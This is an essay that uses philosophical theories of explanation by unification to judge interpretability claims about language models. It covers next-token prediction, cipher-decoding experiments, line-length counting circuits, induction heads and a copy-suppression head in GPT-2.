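Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that even a strict demand for stringency would fail, because stringency can be faked. The argument first appeared in his 2007 article *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary Nor Sufficient for Explanation*. One can collect all the conclusions that any respectable pattern yields and write a new pattern, "α, therefore α", in which α may be replaced only with one of those conclusions. The new pattern yields the same conclusions and is at least as stringent, because it allows no more replacements. Doing this for every pattern in a generating set produces a rival set that is just as unifying by Kitcher's criteria, but in which every fact explains itself.

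For the language model, the fake looks like this:

1. The model output t after c.
2. Therefore, the model output t after c.

The filling instructions allow only prompts whose last token also occurs earlier in the prompt, and they allow t to be replaced only with the token that followed that earlier occurrence. For the prompt about Anna, t can only be "Petrov", just as in Induction. Everything about copying is now in the filling instructions, and the argument itself contains no head, attention, or step between prompt and output.

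Kitcher saw part of this problem in 1981 and added a test, which Gijsbers quotes. The test removes the restrictions from a pattern's filling instructions, so that any expression of the right grammatical type is allowed. If the pattern could then yield any sentence, its unification is spurious, because the remaining vocabulary does not limit what can be derived. The plain pattern "α, therefore α" fails this test.

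Gijsbers replies that the test excludes some good explanations and admits some bad ones. For example, we can explain why a rose is red by saying that John planted it and that John plants only red roses. This is a real explanation, but it fails the test because its form is "α; if α then β; therefore β", which yields any sentence at all once the restrictions are removed. But "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" passes, because however it is filled in, it yields only sentences about things being bigger than the moon. The fake version of Induction passes for the same reason, since without its restrictions it still yields only sentences about what the model output.

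Gijsbers takes a better remedy, counting premises, from the philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert. In their theory, a body of knowledge becomes more unified when more of the data can be derived from fewer basic assumptions. An observation raises unification only if someone has derived it from something else. A new basic hypothesis lowers unification by more than explaining a single observation raises it, and complex hypotheses lower it more than simple ones. A self-explanation adds no unification because it derives only what it already assumes.

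Suppose a researcher has collected the outputs for 500 prompts. The fake pattern uses all 500 outputs as premises and explains none of them. Induction adds two general hypotheses about head h, which are counted only once, and derives an output for every prompt where its other premises hold. Friedman's original proposal to reduce the number of brute facts would have given a similar result. Kitcher counted patterns instead, and so lost the protection against self-explanation that counting premises provides.

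### "It copies the relevant token"

Interpretability researchers are unlikely to write "α, therefore α", but a less obvious version can easily slip into their work. Consider the claim that a model copies the relevant token:

1. In prompt c, t was the relevant token.
2. The model copies the relevant token.
3. Therefore, the model output t after c.

Although only one token in a prompt can be the relevant one, this claim is less specific than Induction if the researcher decides which token was relevant after seeing the output. If the model writes "Petrov" after the prompt about Anna, the researcher can say the surname was relevant because the text had just repeated Anna's first name. If it writes "met", the verb was relevant because the sentence needed one. If it writes "Reyes", he was relevant because Anna had met him. The prompt contains nine different tokens, and with a little ingenuity the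 researcher can make the pattern fit any of them. The claim is then equivalent to "it will output some token from the prompt", although it sounds much more precise. And if the model writes "laughed" and she says it wasn't copying this time, the claim rules out no output.

The problem is how the researcher fills in the blank. Something other than the result has to determine what goes there, as with the linkage of two genes. To check this, one can give two researchers the prompt before anyone has run the model and ask them to write down what should replace t. Both will write "Petrov" for Induction, but they may well disagree about "the relevant token", and if they do, the pattern was less stringent than it seemed.

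A researcher might then define "relevant" in advance with a list of features, such as the token that followed the earlier occurrence if the last token is a repeated name, the matching bracket if the text is computer code, or the key of the piece if the text is about a symphony. Kitcher also has an answer to this, which he developed for a puzzle about shadows. One can calculate the height of a tower from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Kitcher argues that scientists already explain the sizes of objects by how the objects came to exist and what has happened to them since. This pattern also covers unlit objects, which cast no shadow, so explaining heights by shadows would either cover fewer cases or add an unnecessary pattern.

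Someone who defends explaining an object's size by its shadow could try to cover every case by appealing to the shadow the object would cast. A tower would cast one if it were lit, a pane of glass if it were painted, and an embryo's gut if it were first unrolled. Kitcher objects that this joins unrelated properties with "or". He requires the terms in a pattern to be projectable, meaning that observing some instances gives reason to expect the same of others. A pattern that breaks this rule must be split into patterns that obey it, and each of those counts as a separate pattern.

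Under the same rule, "the relevant token" covers at least three patterns, one for names, one for brackets and one for musical keys, because seeing a model copy a hundred surnames correctly gives little reason to expect it to close a hundred brackets.

Kitcher does not intend this rule to stop scientists from unifying phenomena that had seemed unrelated. Before James Clerk Maxwell, physicists saw no connection between light and electromagnetism. His theory brought both under a description that physicists already understood, a transverse wave travelling at a certain speed. Interpretability researchers could justify an abstract term in a similar way. If they found that a head uses the same steps to copy surnames and brackets, one broad pattern would replace two narrow ones and still exclude many outputs. Until they find such evidence, researchers who use the broad term are assuming a unity that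 may not exist.

Banning artificial terms doesn't obviously rule out the fake version of Induction, since "the token that followed the earlier occurrence" is an ordinary description. Gijsbers also denies that Kitcher's theory can establish why causes explain their effects and not the other way round. This is less of a problem for neural networks, because researchers can establish the direction of causation by experiment. Silencing a head early in the network can change the output, but replacing the chosen token after the model has finished can't change what the head did.

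### The obsessive unifier

Another worry is that scientists looking for unity might find it where there is none. Kitcher attributes this worry to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked what would happen to the theory if the world weren't unified. Kitcher imagines an "obsessive unifier" who derives everything from a few neat patterns even though the real causes are varied. This is a practical concern for neural networks. A model might complete names with one set of heads and brackets with another, and a researcher too eager to find induction heads could describe both as induction.

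Kitcher's metaphysical answer is that no facts about causes exist independently of the search for order. A cause is whatever would appear in the best unified account that science would reach if it continued indefinitely. That account might still need many patterns, so he isn't committed to a tidy world. *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* (Roland 2008) quotes his later, more practical answer, which is that scientists will notice that no single pattern can be filled in truthfully for every case, and so will have to use several. This works for a stringent pattern such as Induction, because a researcher who looks for the head's contribution in the bracket examples and doesn't find it has to give up on the pattern there. It doesn't work for "the relevant token", because that phrase can be filled in truthfully for every case.

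Roland argues that the practical answer fails for stringent patterns as well. We can put "God willed that" in front of each premise of any pattern, such as the one that explains shared traits by common descent, and add the premise that whatever God wills happens. The conclusion still follows. Doing this to every pattern in science doesn't change the number of patterns, the number of conclusions, or the stringency, since anyone who can fill in the original pattern can fill in the new one, and vice versa. The new patterns might even count as better unified, because they all share a common core, which Kitcher said in 1981 increases unifying power.

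An interpretability researcher could construct a secular equivalent by writing "training brought it about that" before every statement about what an attention head does, and adding that whatever training brings about is the case. Unlike the theological version, this would be true. It would make every explanation of every model look like an instance of one theory, but it would add nothing about how any of the models works.

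The natural reply is that the additions are idle. Kitcher makes a similar point about a magician who can "hex" table salt by muttering over it. If all salt is hexable, one could explain why a sample dissolves by saying that it is hexable salt, but Kitcher would delete "hexable" on grounds of simplicity. Roland answers that Kitcher can't use this reply because, in Kitcher's theory, what counts as a real cause depends on which patterns scientists have accepted. He therefore can't dismiss God as idle before deciding between the patterns with and without God.

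Roland's answer is convincing about causes but less so about length. He concludes that Kitcher can't show that God is superfluous for unifying, for explaining, or as an item in the world without arguing in a circle. But counting words or premises doesn't require a judgment about what is real. The version with God has an extra premise and longer sentences, and it yields nothing more. The extra hypothesis would also count against it under Schurz and Lambert's rules. A unificationist who penalizes length can therefore reject Roland's patterns, but must add a criterion to Kitcher's three.

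Roland's remedy is to accept that the world has a causal order independent of anyone's explanations. Kitcher resists this because he doubts that people could ever know about such an order. His doubt has less force for a neural network than for the history of life, because researchers can silence head h, swap its activations and see what changes. But they still need patterns to decide which head to silence and what its activations might stand for, and Kitcher points out that scientists design controlled experiments using causal beliefs they already hold.

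### How current interpretability methods do

Most interpretability methods don't try to unify very much, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi. They rated several methods by how well each takes account of a list of explanatory virtues, on a scale of well, moderately or poorly, and gave these three the lowest rating for unification:

- clustering, which sorts a model's inputs or activations into groups of similar ones
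- sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that researchers train to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary
- circuit analysis, which looks for the components that perform a particular task

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, based on a rubric that uses the Bayesian sense of unification, which differs slightly from Kitcher's. But their reasons for the ratings fit his account well.

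Ayonrinde and Jaburi mainly criticize circuit analysis for studying one circuit at a time and paying little attention to how circuits are related or what they are made of. An explanation that reveals components shared between two tasks usually gets no extra credit, because researchers can check the standard criteria on one task alone. These criteria are that a circuit behaves like the full model on its task, leaves nothing out and contains nothing unnecessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the field has few general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. In Kitcher's terms, a collection of separate circuits is a large set of stringent patterns that each yield few conclusions, which is the opposite fault to that of "it predicts the next token".

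Sparse autoencoders do somewhat better in one respect, since a single dictionary has to serve for all the activations in a layer. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that researchers often enlarge the dictionary, or let more features be active at once, without a clear justification. Each addition makes it easier to fit any set of activations. Some of the features also have little effect on what the model does, so they work as free parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare counting and sorting a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

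They would like explanations built from units that recur across tasks and subjects within one model, and also across models, though the search for structures common to different models has had mixed results. Their example is the induction head, which they say models reuse for many tasks.

A low rating for unification doesn't show that these methods give false results. If a network handles two tasks with separate components, two circuits are the correct explanation, and merging them would be a mistake. But a researcher who studies each task in isolation will report two circuits even if the network uses the same heads for both.

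## The claim that a model just predicts the next token

"It predicts the next token" explains nothing if it describes only what a model outputs. But people also use the phrase to describe how developers trained the model or how the model computes its output, and those claims can be false.

| Meaning | What the sentence describes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | What the model returns | A model that returned something other than token probabilities |
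| Pretraining objective | What the first stage of training adjusted the weights to do | A model that developers had pretrained on some other task |
| Internal computation | The steps between prompt and output | A step that the proposed computation has no place for |

### The output format

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a large language model in one sentence as a machine that predicts the next token. The definition tells a newcomer what the machine returns, but it can't explain why a model writes one thing and not another, because any way of producing whole documents can be redescribed as a way of predicting next tokens. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

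P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A poet might compose each line in her head before she speaks, choosing "red sky at night" 60 per cent of the time and "red sky at dawn" 40 per cent of the time. A machine that says "red sky at" and then picks "night" with a probability of 0.6 and "dawn" with a probability of 0.4 will produce each line as often as she does. A listener can't tell from the words which of them planned the ending. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes generating a document by repeatedly predicting the next token as statistically equivalent to generating the full document.

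*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists "just next-token predictors" as a misconception, although it accepts that current models do predict next tokens. Predicting tokens also doesn't limit a model to conversation. If a developer connects a model to other software, some of the tokens can be commands, and the results come back as text for the model to process. GeneGPT and the models it was compared with all predicted next tokens, but GeneGPT, which had access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics tasks, while the models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

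Producing tokens in order rules out almost nothing of interest except revision. The model can't change a token it has already produced, though it can write a correction later.

### The pretraining objective

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its log loss on the next token. In this sense, saying that a model "predicts the next token" describes how it was trained. From this description alone, we can predict only that the model will have a low loss on text like its training text.

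The claim that a model just predicts the next token implies more than it seems to. *Provable Long-Range Benefits* shows that if a test can distinguish the next several tokens a model generates from real text, then the model's loss on single tokens can be reduced. A model that predicts single tokens well enough must therefore get longer stretches right too. So we can't conclude that a model is unable to write coherent longer passages just because it was trained on one token at a time.

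But the objective alone isn't enough to predict how well a model will decode a cipher. To predict that, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) added a premise about which texts are common on the internet. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.) A journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

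Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends less on hidden food. Biologists can predict this difference from the problem each bird has to solve. McCoy and colleagues used similar reasoning to predict that language models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the probability of the question to matter too, but less.

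It isn't obvious why the probability of the answer should matter, since a coded message has only one correct decoding, however odd the sentence. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer)

If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second wouldn't matter. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the second factor makes the more common ones more likely. Suppose the input is the coded form of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and the first factor is nine times as large for "owl" as for "own", but "own" is a thousand times as common in that position. The wrong answer is then about 111 times as likely as the right one. These ratios are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own". McCoy and colleagues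 claim only that a model's errors should look as if it computed the two factors separately, not that it actually does.

"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Several of these used 100 ordinary sentences from a news site and less likely versions of each. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then, with the inner words shuffled, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The probabilities came from an older model, GPT-2, so the meaning of "likely" was fixed in advance and independently of the models being tested, as Kitcher's filling instructions are supposed to do.

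GPT-4's accuracy fell on each of these tasks when the correct answer was unlikely:

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message by moving each letter back 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of several words | 76% | 67% |

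In the swapping task, likely answers came with likely questions, so the comparison doesn't fully separate their effects, although further experiments suggested that the probability of the answers was responsible. The probability of the question had a weaker effect, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly put 21 per cent of likely sentences and 11 per cent of unlikely ones into the 13-place cipher, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

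The difference between common and rare tasks is more striking. When the answers were likely sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages in which each letter had been shifted by one place and 76 per cent of those shifted by three, but only 2 per cent of those shifted by two. Shifting letters by two places is no harder than shifting them by three, but hardly anybody does it. Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and writers who explain ciphers often follow him.

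In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" appears about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", and McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80 per cent of the time in alphabetical order and 32 per cent in reverse. Their premise predicted no large difference for numbers, because "descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "ascending order", and GPT-4 scored 80 and 82 per cent on the two tasks. If models simply had trouble with anything backwards, GPT-4's scores should have shown a gap for numbers as well.

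One result fits the prediction less well. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, so it is by far the most common shift in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents than the web sample. That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published the training text, so a researcher could explain away any awkward result in the same way. The prediction is specific only if researchers choose the sample of text beforehand and keep to it.

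The prediction also applies only where a model makes mistakes. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them, so a perfect score on both versions of a task would not count against their claim.

Predicting which sorting order should be harder for GPT-4 requires both the word counts and a premise about training that connects them to the model. But predicting a difference between common and rare tasks requires only that the model learned from this text somehow, because neural networks generally do better on tasks they have seen more often. The effect of likely answers depends more directly on training the model to assign probabilities to text, so it is better evidence that next-token prediction in particular has shaped the model.

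### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

McCoy and colleagues set aside the later training that makes a model follow instructions. They reasoned that pretraining takes much longer and probably shapes the model more. OpenAI's o1 was a harder case because it had also been trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model produces attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the weights change so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. OpenAI used it to make o1 write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

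McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. Its accuracy on the 13-place cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, and performed about equally well on rare and common tasks until they were made harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting depended on later letters, o1 was better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

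The length of o1's reasoning provided another measure, which still works when accuracy is close to perfect. OpenAI hides the reasoning but reports its length in tokens. The model scored 100 per cent when joining the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when joining the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. However, length barely differed in three of the five pairs of tasks, so this measure only partly supports the prediction.

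GPT-4 and the o1 preview are old models, so these percentages don't indicate how a current model would score. The method is still useful, but reinforcement learning changes the premises it needs. In pretraining, the correct answer at every position in a text is the token that came next, whereas in reinforcement learning there may be no existing text to predict, only a score for the attempt. After such training, the probability a model gives to "therefore" is no longer just an estimate of how often "therefore" follows in some body of text. The model still outputs next-token probabilities, but "its developers trained it to predict the next token" describes only part of its training. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) draws a similar contrast, suggesting that o1's reasoning probably relies on maximising reward as well as minimising prediction error.

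A researcher who wants to predict how such a model will behave therefore needs to know which answers earned high scores, as well as which texts are common. The danger is that these two premises together can explain either result. If o1 does equally well on common and rare tasks, one can attribute that to its training in reasoning, and if it doesn't, to pretraining. McCoy and colleagues described both outcomes as possible before reporting their results, and afterwards they called the mixed results consistent with their approach, but the alternatives would have been consistent with it too. The experiment did test the narrower claim that likely answers would still have an advantage after training in reasoning, and the results could have contradicted that claim.

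### Whether "just" is justified

Later training is also the basis of a philosophical objection to the word "just". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why people who describe a model this way don't call it "just a number cruncher", since at bottom it only multiplies and adds. They answer that training adjusted the number crunching to produce good predictions. But if adjustment for a purpose justifies calling the model a predictor, then later adjustment for answering questions or giving advice justifies calling it a question answerer or an adviser.

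Grzankowski and colleagues argue that language models are like Play-Doh and unlike WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started adding colours and moulds for children. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and haven't changed the basic product much, so Grzankowski and colleagues count it as a water displacer that happens to lubricate.

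This is a reasonable argument about what to call a model, but it doesn't explain much about what the model does. The description "it gives advice" fits a model that gives good advice, bad advice, or advice about almost anything.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that next-token prediction alone can't explain why models have different abilities. Suppose one system has learned to answer questions about baseball and another to give advice on baking. Both predict next tokens, but the first can name pitchers from the 1970s and is poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. They compare people who explain models only by next-token prediction with biologists who tried to explain evolution entirely through genes. In both cases, they argue, an account of how something is assembled leaves out how the finished product is organised.

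Grzankowski and colleagues are right that saying two systems both predict the next token can't explain the difference between them. But adding that one trained on texts about baseball and the other on recipes explains much of the difference, and is consistent with both being next-token predictors. Grzankowski and colleagues add that models are also "token network mapping devices", meaning that models learn how tokens are associated across sentences and paragraphs. This doesn't explain the difference either unless we specify which associations each system learned.

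The blogger Scott Alexander objects on different grounds in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He argues that even if a model were trained only to predict the next token, its internal steps wouldn't have to look like next-token prediction. Evolution shaped human beings to survive and reproduce, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about survival or reproduction. He adds that, according to an influential neuroscience theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory inputs, and nobody concludes from this that people don't really think.

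Alexander's distinction doesn't conflict with the results on ciphers. Training can affect which errors a model makes without determining how it computes its answers, and he accepts that different prediction tasks produce different strengths and weaknesses. He also suggests that the inside of a model probably looks like a model of the world. This claim is also broad and needs evidence from inside a network as much as the claim he rejects.

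### How a model predicts a line break

His main example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Many documents have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts them has to predict where each line ends. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, and the current line has 42 so far and reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". A space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the next token should be a line break. If the sentence were about element 50 instead, "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46.

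A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction. If "it just predicts the next token" means that the model looks up what usually follows the last few words, the claim is specific enough to test, and it is wrong. The words "also called" come before the gap in both sentences, but the correct next token differs.

We can guess from the pretraining objective what the model must compute. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* argues that the internal representations of models trained to predict the next token correspond to predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the earlier text that keep everything relevant to predicting the rest. For text with a fixed line width, a good summary has to include something like the length of the current line. The tokens aren't labelled with their lengths, so the model has to compute this. But the objective doesn't determine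 where in the network this happens or how the network represents the result.

Gurnee and colleagues found these steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the lengths of the tokens into an estimate of how many characters the current line contains.
2. A partly different set of heads estimates the width of earlier lines, and the model represents this width at the line breaks.
3. Other heads, which they call boundary heads, compare the count with the width.
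4. Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of characters left with the length of the likely next word.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a winding curve, almost all of it within six dimensions. With only one dimension, the model would have to squeeze neighbouring counts together or use an enormous range of values, while 150 separate dimensions would be wasteful. A probe that assumes the count is represented along a straight line still explains 98.5 per cent of the count's variance.

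The curve also makes it easier to compare the character count with the line width. A boundary head rotates the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model uses several with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes the two cases.

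This explanation is both broad and specific. The same rotation works for any line width, and Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on widths from 15 to 150 characters. The explanation also implies that changing one particular part of the activations should move the line breaks and do little else.

To test this, they removed the part of an early layer's activity that represents the count. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. They also replaced the count in the sentence about aluminium by subtracting the average activations for the true count and adding the average for another count. This changed the model's prediction of a line break while the prompt stayed the same, even when they altered only the six dimensions that contain the curve. A table of which words follow which contains no count that could be changed in this way. The replacement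 used a single prompt, so the removal experiment is better evidence that the count matters generally.

In files that list changes to computer code, some counting heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to the symbols "@@" instead. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used "@@" in another test, which they would have had no reason to try if their explanation had mentioned only next-token prediction. They inserted the symbols into the sentence about aluminium without changing the line's length. The heads then attended to both the symbols and the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the line break, which had previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or punctuation between items, and strings that drew more of the heads'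 attention tended to disrupt it more.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. They also considered a simpler final step, in which the model would shift the probability of every word too long for the line to the line break, but rejected it because it didn't fit the model's probabilities at the ends of lines.

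It is less clear how far the explanation extends to other models. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features in openly available models that respond to particular ranges of positions in a line, much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the automatic labels for these features often left out their role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read examples by hand. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell what each one did only when they tested the features on text whose line widths they had set.

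## The claim that a model uses attention to copy

On a loose reading, "it uses attention to copy" means only that some attention head moves information between positions, as in any standard transformer. This reading doesn't require any copying, since a head can also attend to an earlier token and make the model less likely to repeat it, as one head in GPT-2 does.

To make the claim more specific, a researcher has to state which head is involved, what it attends to and what it does to the output.

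### Induction heads

The best-known specific version comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again. Two heads in different layers can then work together to predict B:

1. When the model processes B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and records, at B's position, that this token was A.
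2. When the model reaches the repeated A, a head in a later layer looks for a position with a record of A, and so attends to B.
3. The later head raises the probability of B.

The later head is the induction head. In the prompt about Anna Petrov, it would find the record of "Anna" at "Petrov" and promote "Petrov". It can do this only when the current token has occurred before.

The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so researchers can test it on random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties it shows on a repeated random sequence. One is prefix matching, which they score as the average share of the head's attention that goes to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. The other is copying, which means the head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to.

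They then asked how much of in-context learning these heads explain. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change occurred in a one-layer model, as the mechanism predicts, because a head can't use the output of another head in its own layer.

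Two things that happen together could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head match against a blend of a token and the token before it, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run removal experiments on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as medium and correlational.

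The claim also predicts a particular mistake. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. While induction heads were forming, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" because it now predicted another "Dursley". Nobody would expect this mistake from a general improvement in the use of context.

More recent results make the link between a head's score and its importance less certain. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. But removing the single top head significantly reduced copying in only three of the models, and the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the other part of the same layer, the small network that processes each position separately, reduced copying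 at least as much. In the smallest Pythia model, the copying score changed by 2.16 without that network and by 1.41 without the head. Removing one head may understate the role of induction, since other heads can do the same job, but the result rules out the idea that attention alone does the copying.

A head can show some prefix matching without having learned to copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes inserting information about previous tokens from a partly trained model into a model with random weights. This raised the highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads from 0.076 to 0.122. The score is still low, but the increase suggests that prefix matching alone isn't enough to identify a copying mechanism.

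### Fuzzy copying

Literal repetition is a small part of what models do with context, so Olsson and colleagues proposed a broader version. The text contains A\* followed by B\*, then later A, and the model predicts B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B "in some space". They supported it with three heads from a 40-layer model, all of which also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens:

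| What the head does | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text word for word | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps to translate between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches lines that follow the same template | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The template-matching head worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category.

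The templates determine in advance which of these lines count as similar, so the head could have failed the test. The general claim doesn't define similarity in advance. If a researcher decides which earlier text was similar only after seeing the output, "it copies what followed something similar" is as empty as "it copies the relevant token". The wording also obscures a difference in the table. The translation head attends to the right places but has a low copying score, and Olsson and colleagues found that it didn't always directly raise the probability of the word it attended to. They guessed that later layers process its output further.

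### A head that suppresses copying

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain everything that L10H7, one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, does. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its probability, which leaves more for "war". They proposed that whenever earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, this head attends to that token and suppresses it.

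To check this, McDougall and colleagues looked at a large collection of web text for the places where the head did most to reduce the model's loss. They sampled from the top 5 per cent and counted an example as copy suppression only if it met three conditions:

- a token from the text was among the model's ten most confident predictions when it reached the head
- that token was among the two that the head attended to most
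- it was also among the ten whose scores the head lowered most

Of the sampled examples, 80 per cent qualified.

These examples came from the places where the head mattered most, so McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of its behaviour the explanation covers across the whole collection. They removed everything from the head that the explanation doesn't mention. For attention, they kept only the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. For output, they kept only the part that lowers the score of the attended token. They replaced the rest with averages and compared the model's predictions before and after using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As a baseline, they replaced the head's entire direct contribution to the output with an average:

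share explained = 1 − (divergence with the stripped-down head / divergence with no head)

For example, if removing the head changed the predictions by 0.100 and reducing it to the behaviour described changed them by 0.023, the explanation would account for 77 per cent of the head's effect. The actual figure was 76.9 per cent. Restricting only the head's attention preserved 95.2 per cent of the effect, while restricting only its output preserved 81.1 per cent. Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from output that does something other than suppress the token the head attends to.

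The 76.9 per cent figure somewhat overstates how much the explanation accounts for, because the stripped-down head still uses the network's own attention weights, which set how strongly each token is suppressed. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain precisely when suppression happens or how strong it is. Someone with only their explanation could predict which token's probability the head will lower, but not by how much.

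This explanation is both more specific and broader than the ones it replaced. Other researchers had noticed heads that work against the right answer in a task about names, and heads that do the opposite of induction on repeated random tokens. L10H7 ranks first among the heads in GPT-2 Small on both behaviours. A single strict pattern therefore explains behaviour that had seemed to need two explanations, and it also applies to ordinary web text. Its breadth is still limited, because it explains only one head in the model.

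Suppression also helps to explain why other parts of a model often compensate for whatever researchers remove. If they remove the heads that copy a name, the suppressing heads no longer have anything to suppress, so the name loses less probability than expected. In the task about names, L10H7 and a similar head accounted for 39 per cent of this compensation. Similar compensation might be one reason why removing the top induction head has so little effect in GPT-2 models, although this is a guess.

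### Copying tokens and copying words

Induction heads copy one token at a time, which doesn't suit translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once.

Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts in which random tokens led up to a word made of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"), then repeated the random tokens up to the point where the word should start again. They made a second version of each prompt by replacing the first half with unrelated tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. They then took the output of a single head from the intact prompt, inserted it into the altered one just before the word should start, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose one step later. A head that carried only the next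 token would make "w" more likely, so a head that makes "ax" more likely has to carry more of the word.

They called the heads that scored highest on this test concept induction heads. They ran a similar test for token induction heads, using random tokens instead of words and measuring only the next token. The two scores were uncorrelated, and most of the top heads on one test were not top heads on the other. Token induction heads attended to the next token, while concept induction heads attended to the end of the next word.

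Next, Feucht and colleagues removed each group of heads and gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or otherwise transform. For Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, the results were:

| Task | Without the top token induction heads | Without the top concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy falls |
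| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Differences in task difficulty can't explain the damage from removing one group, because removing the other group has the opposite effect. The model can still copy English words after either removal because the remaining group can copy them.

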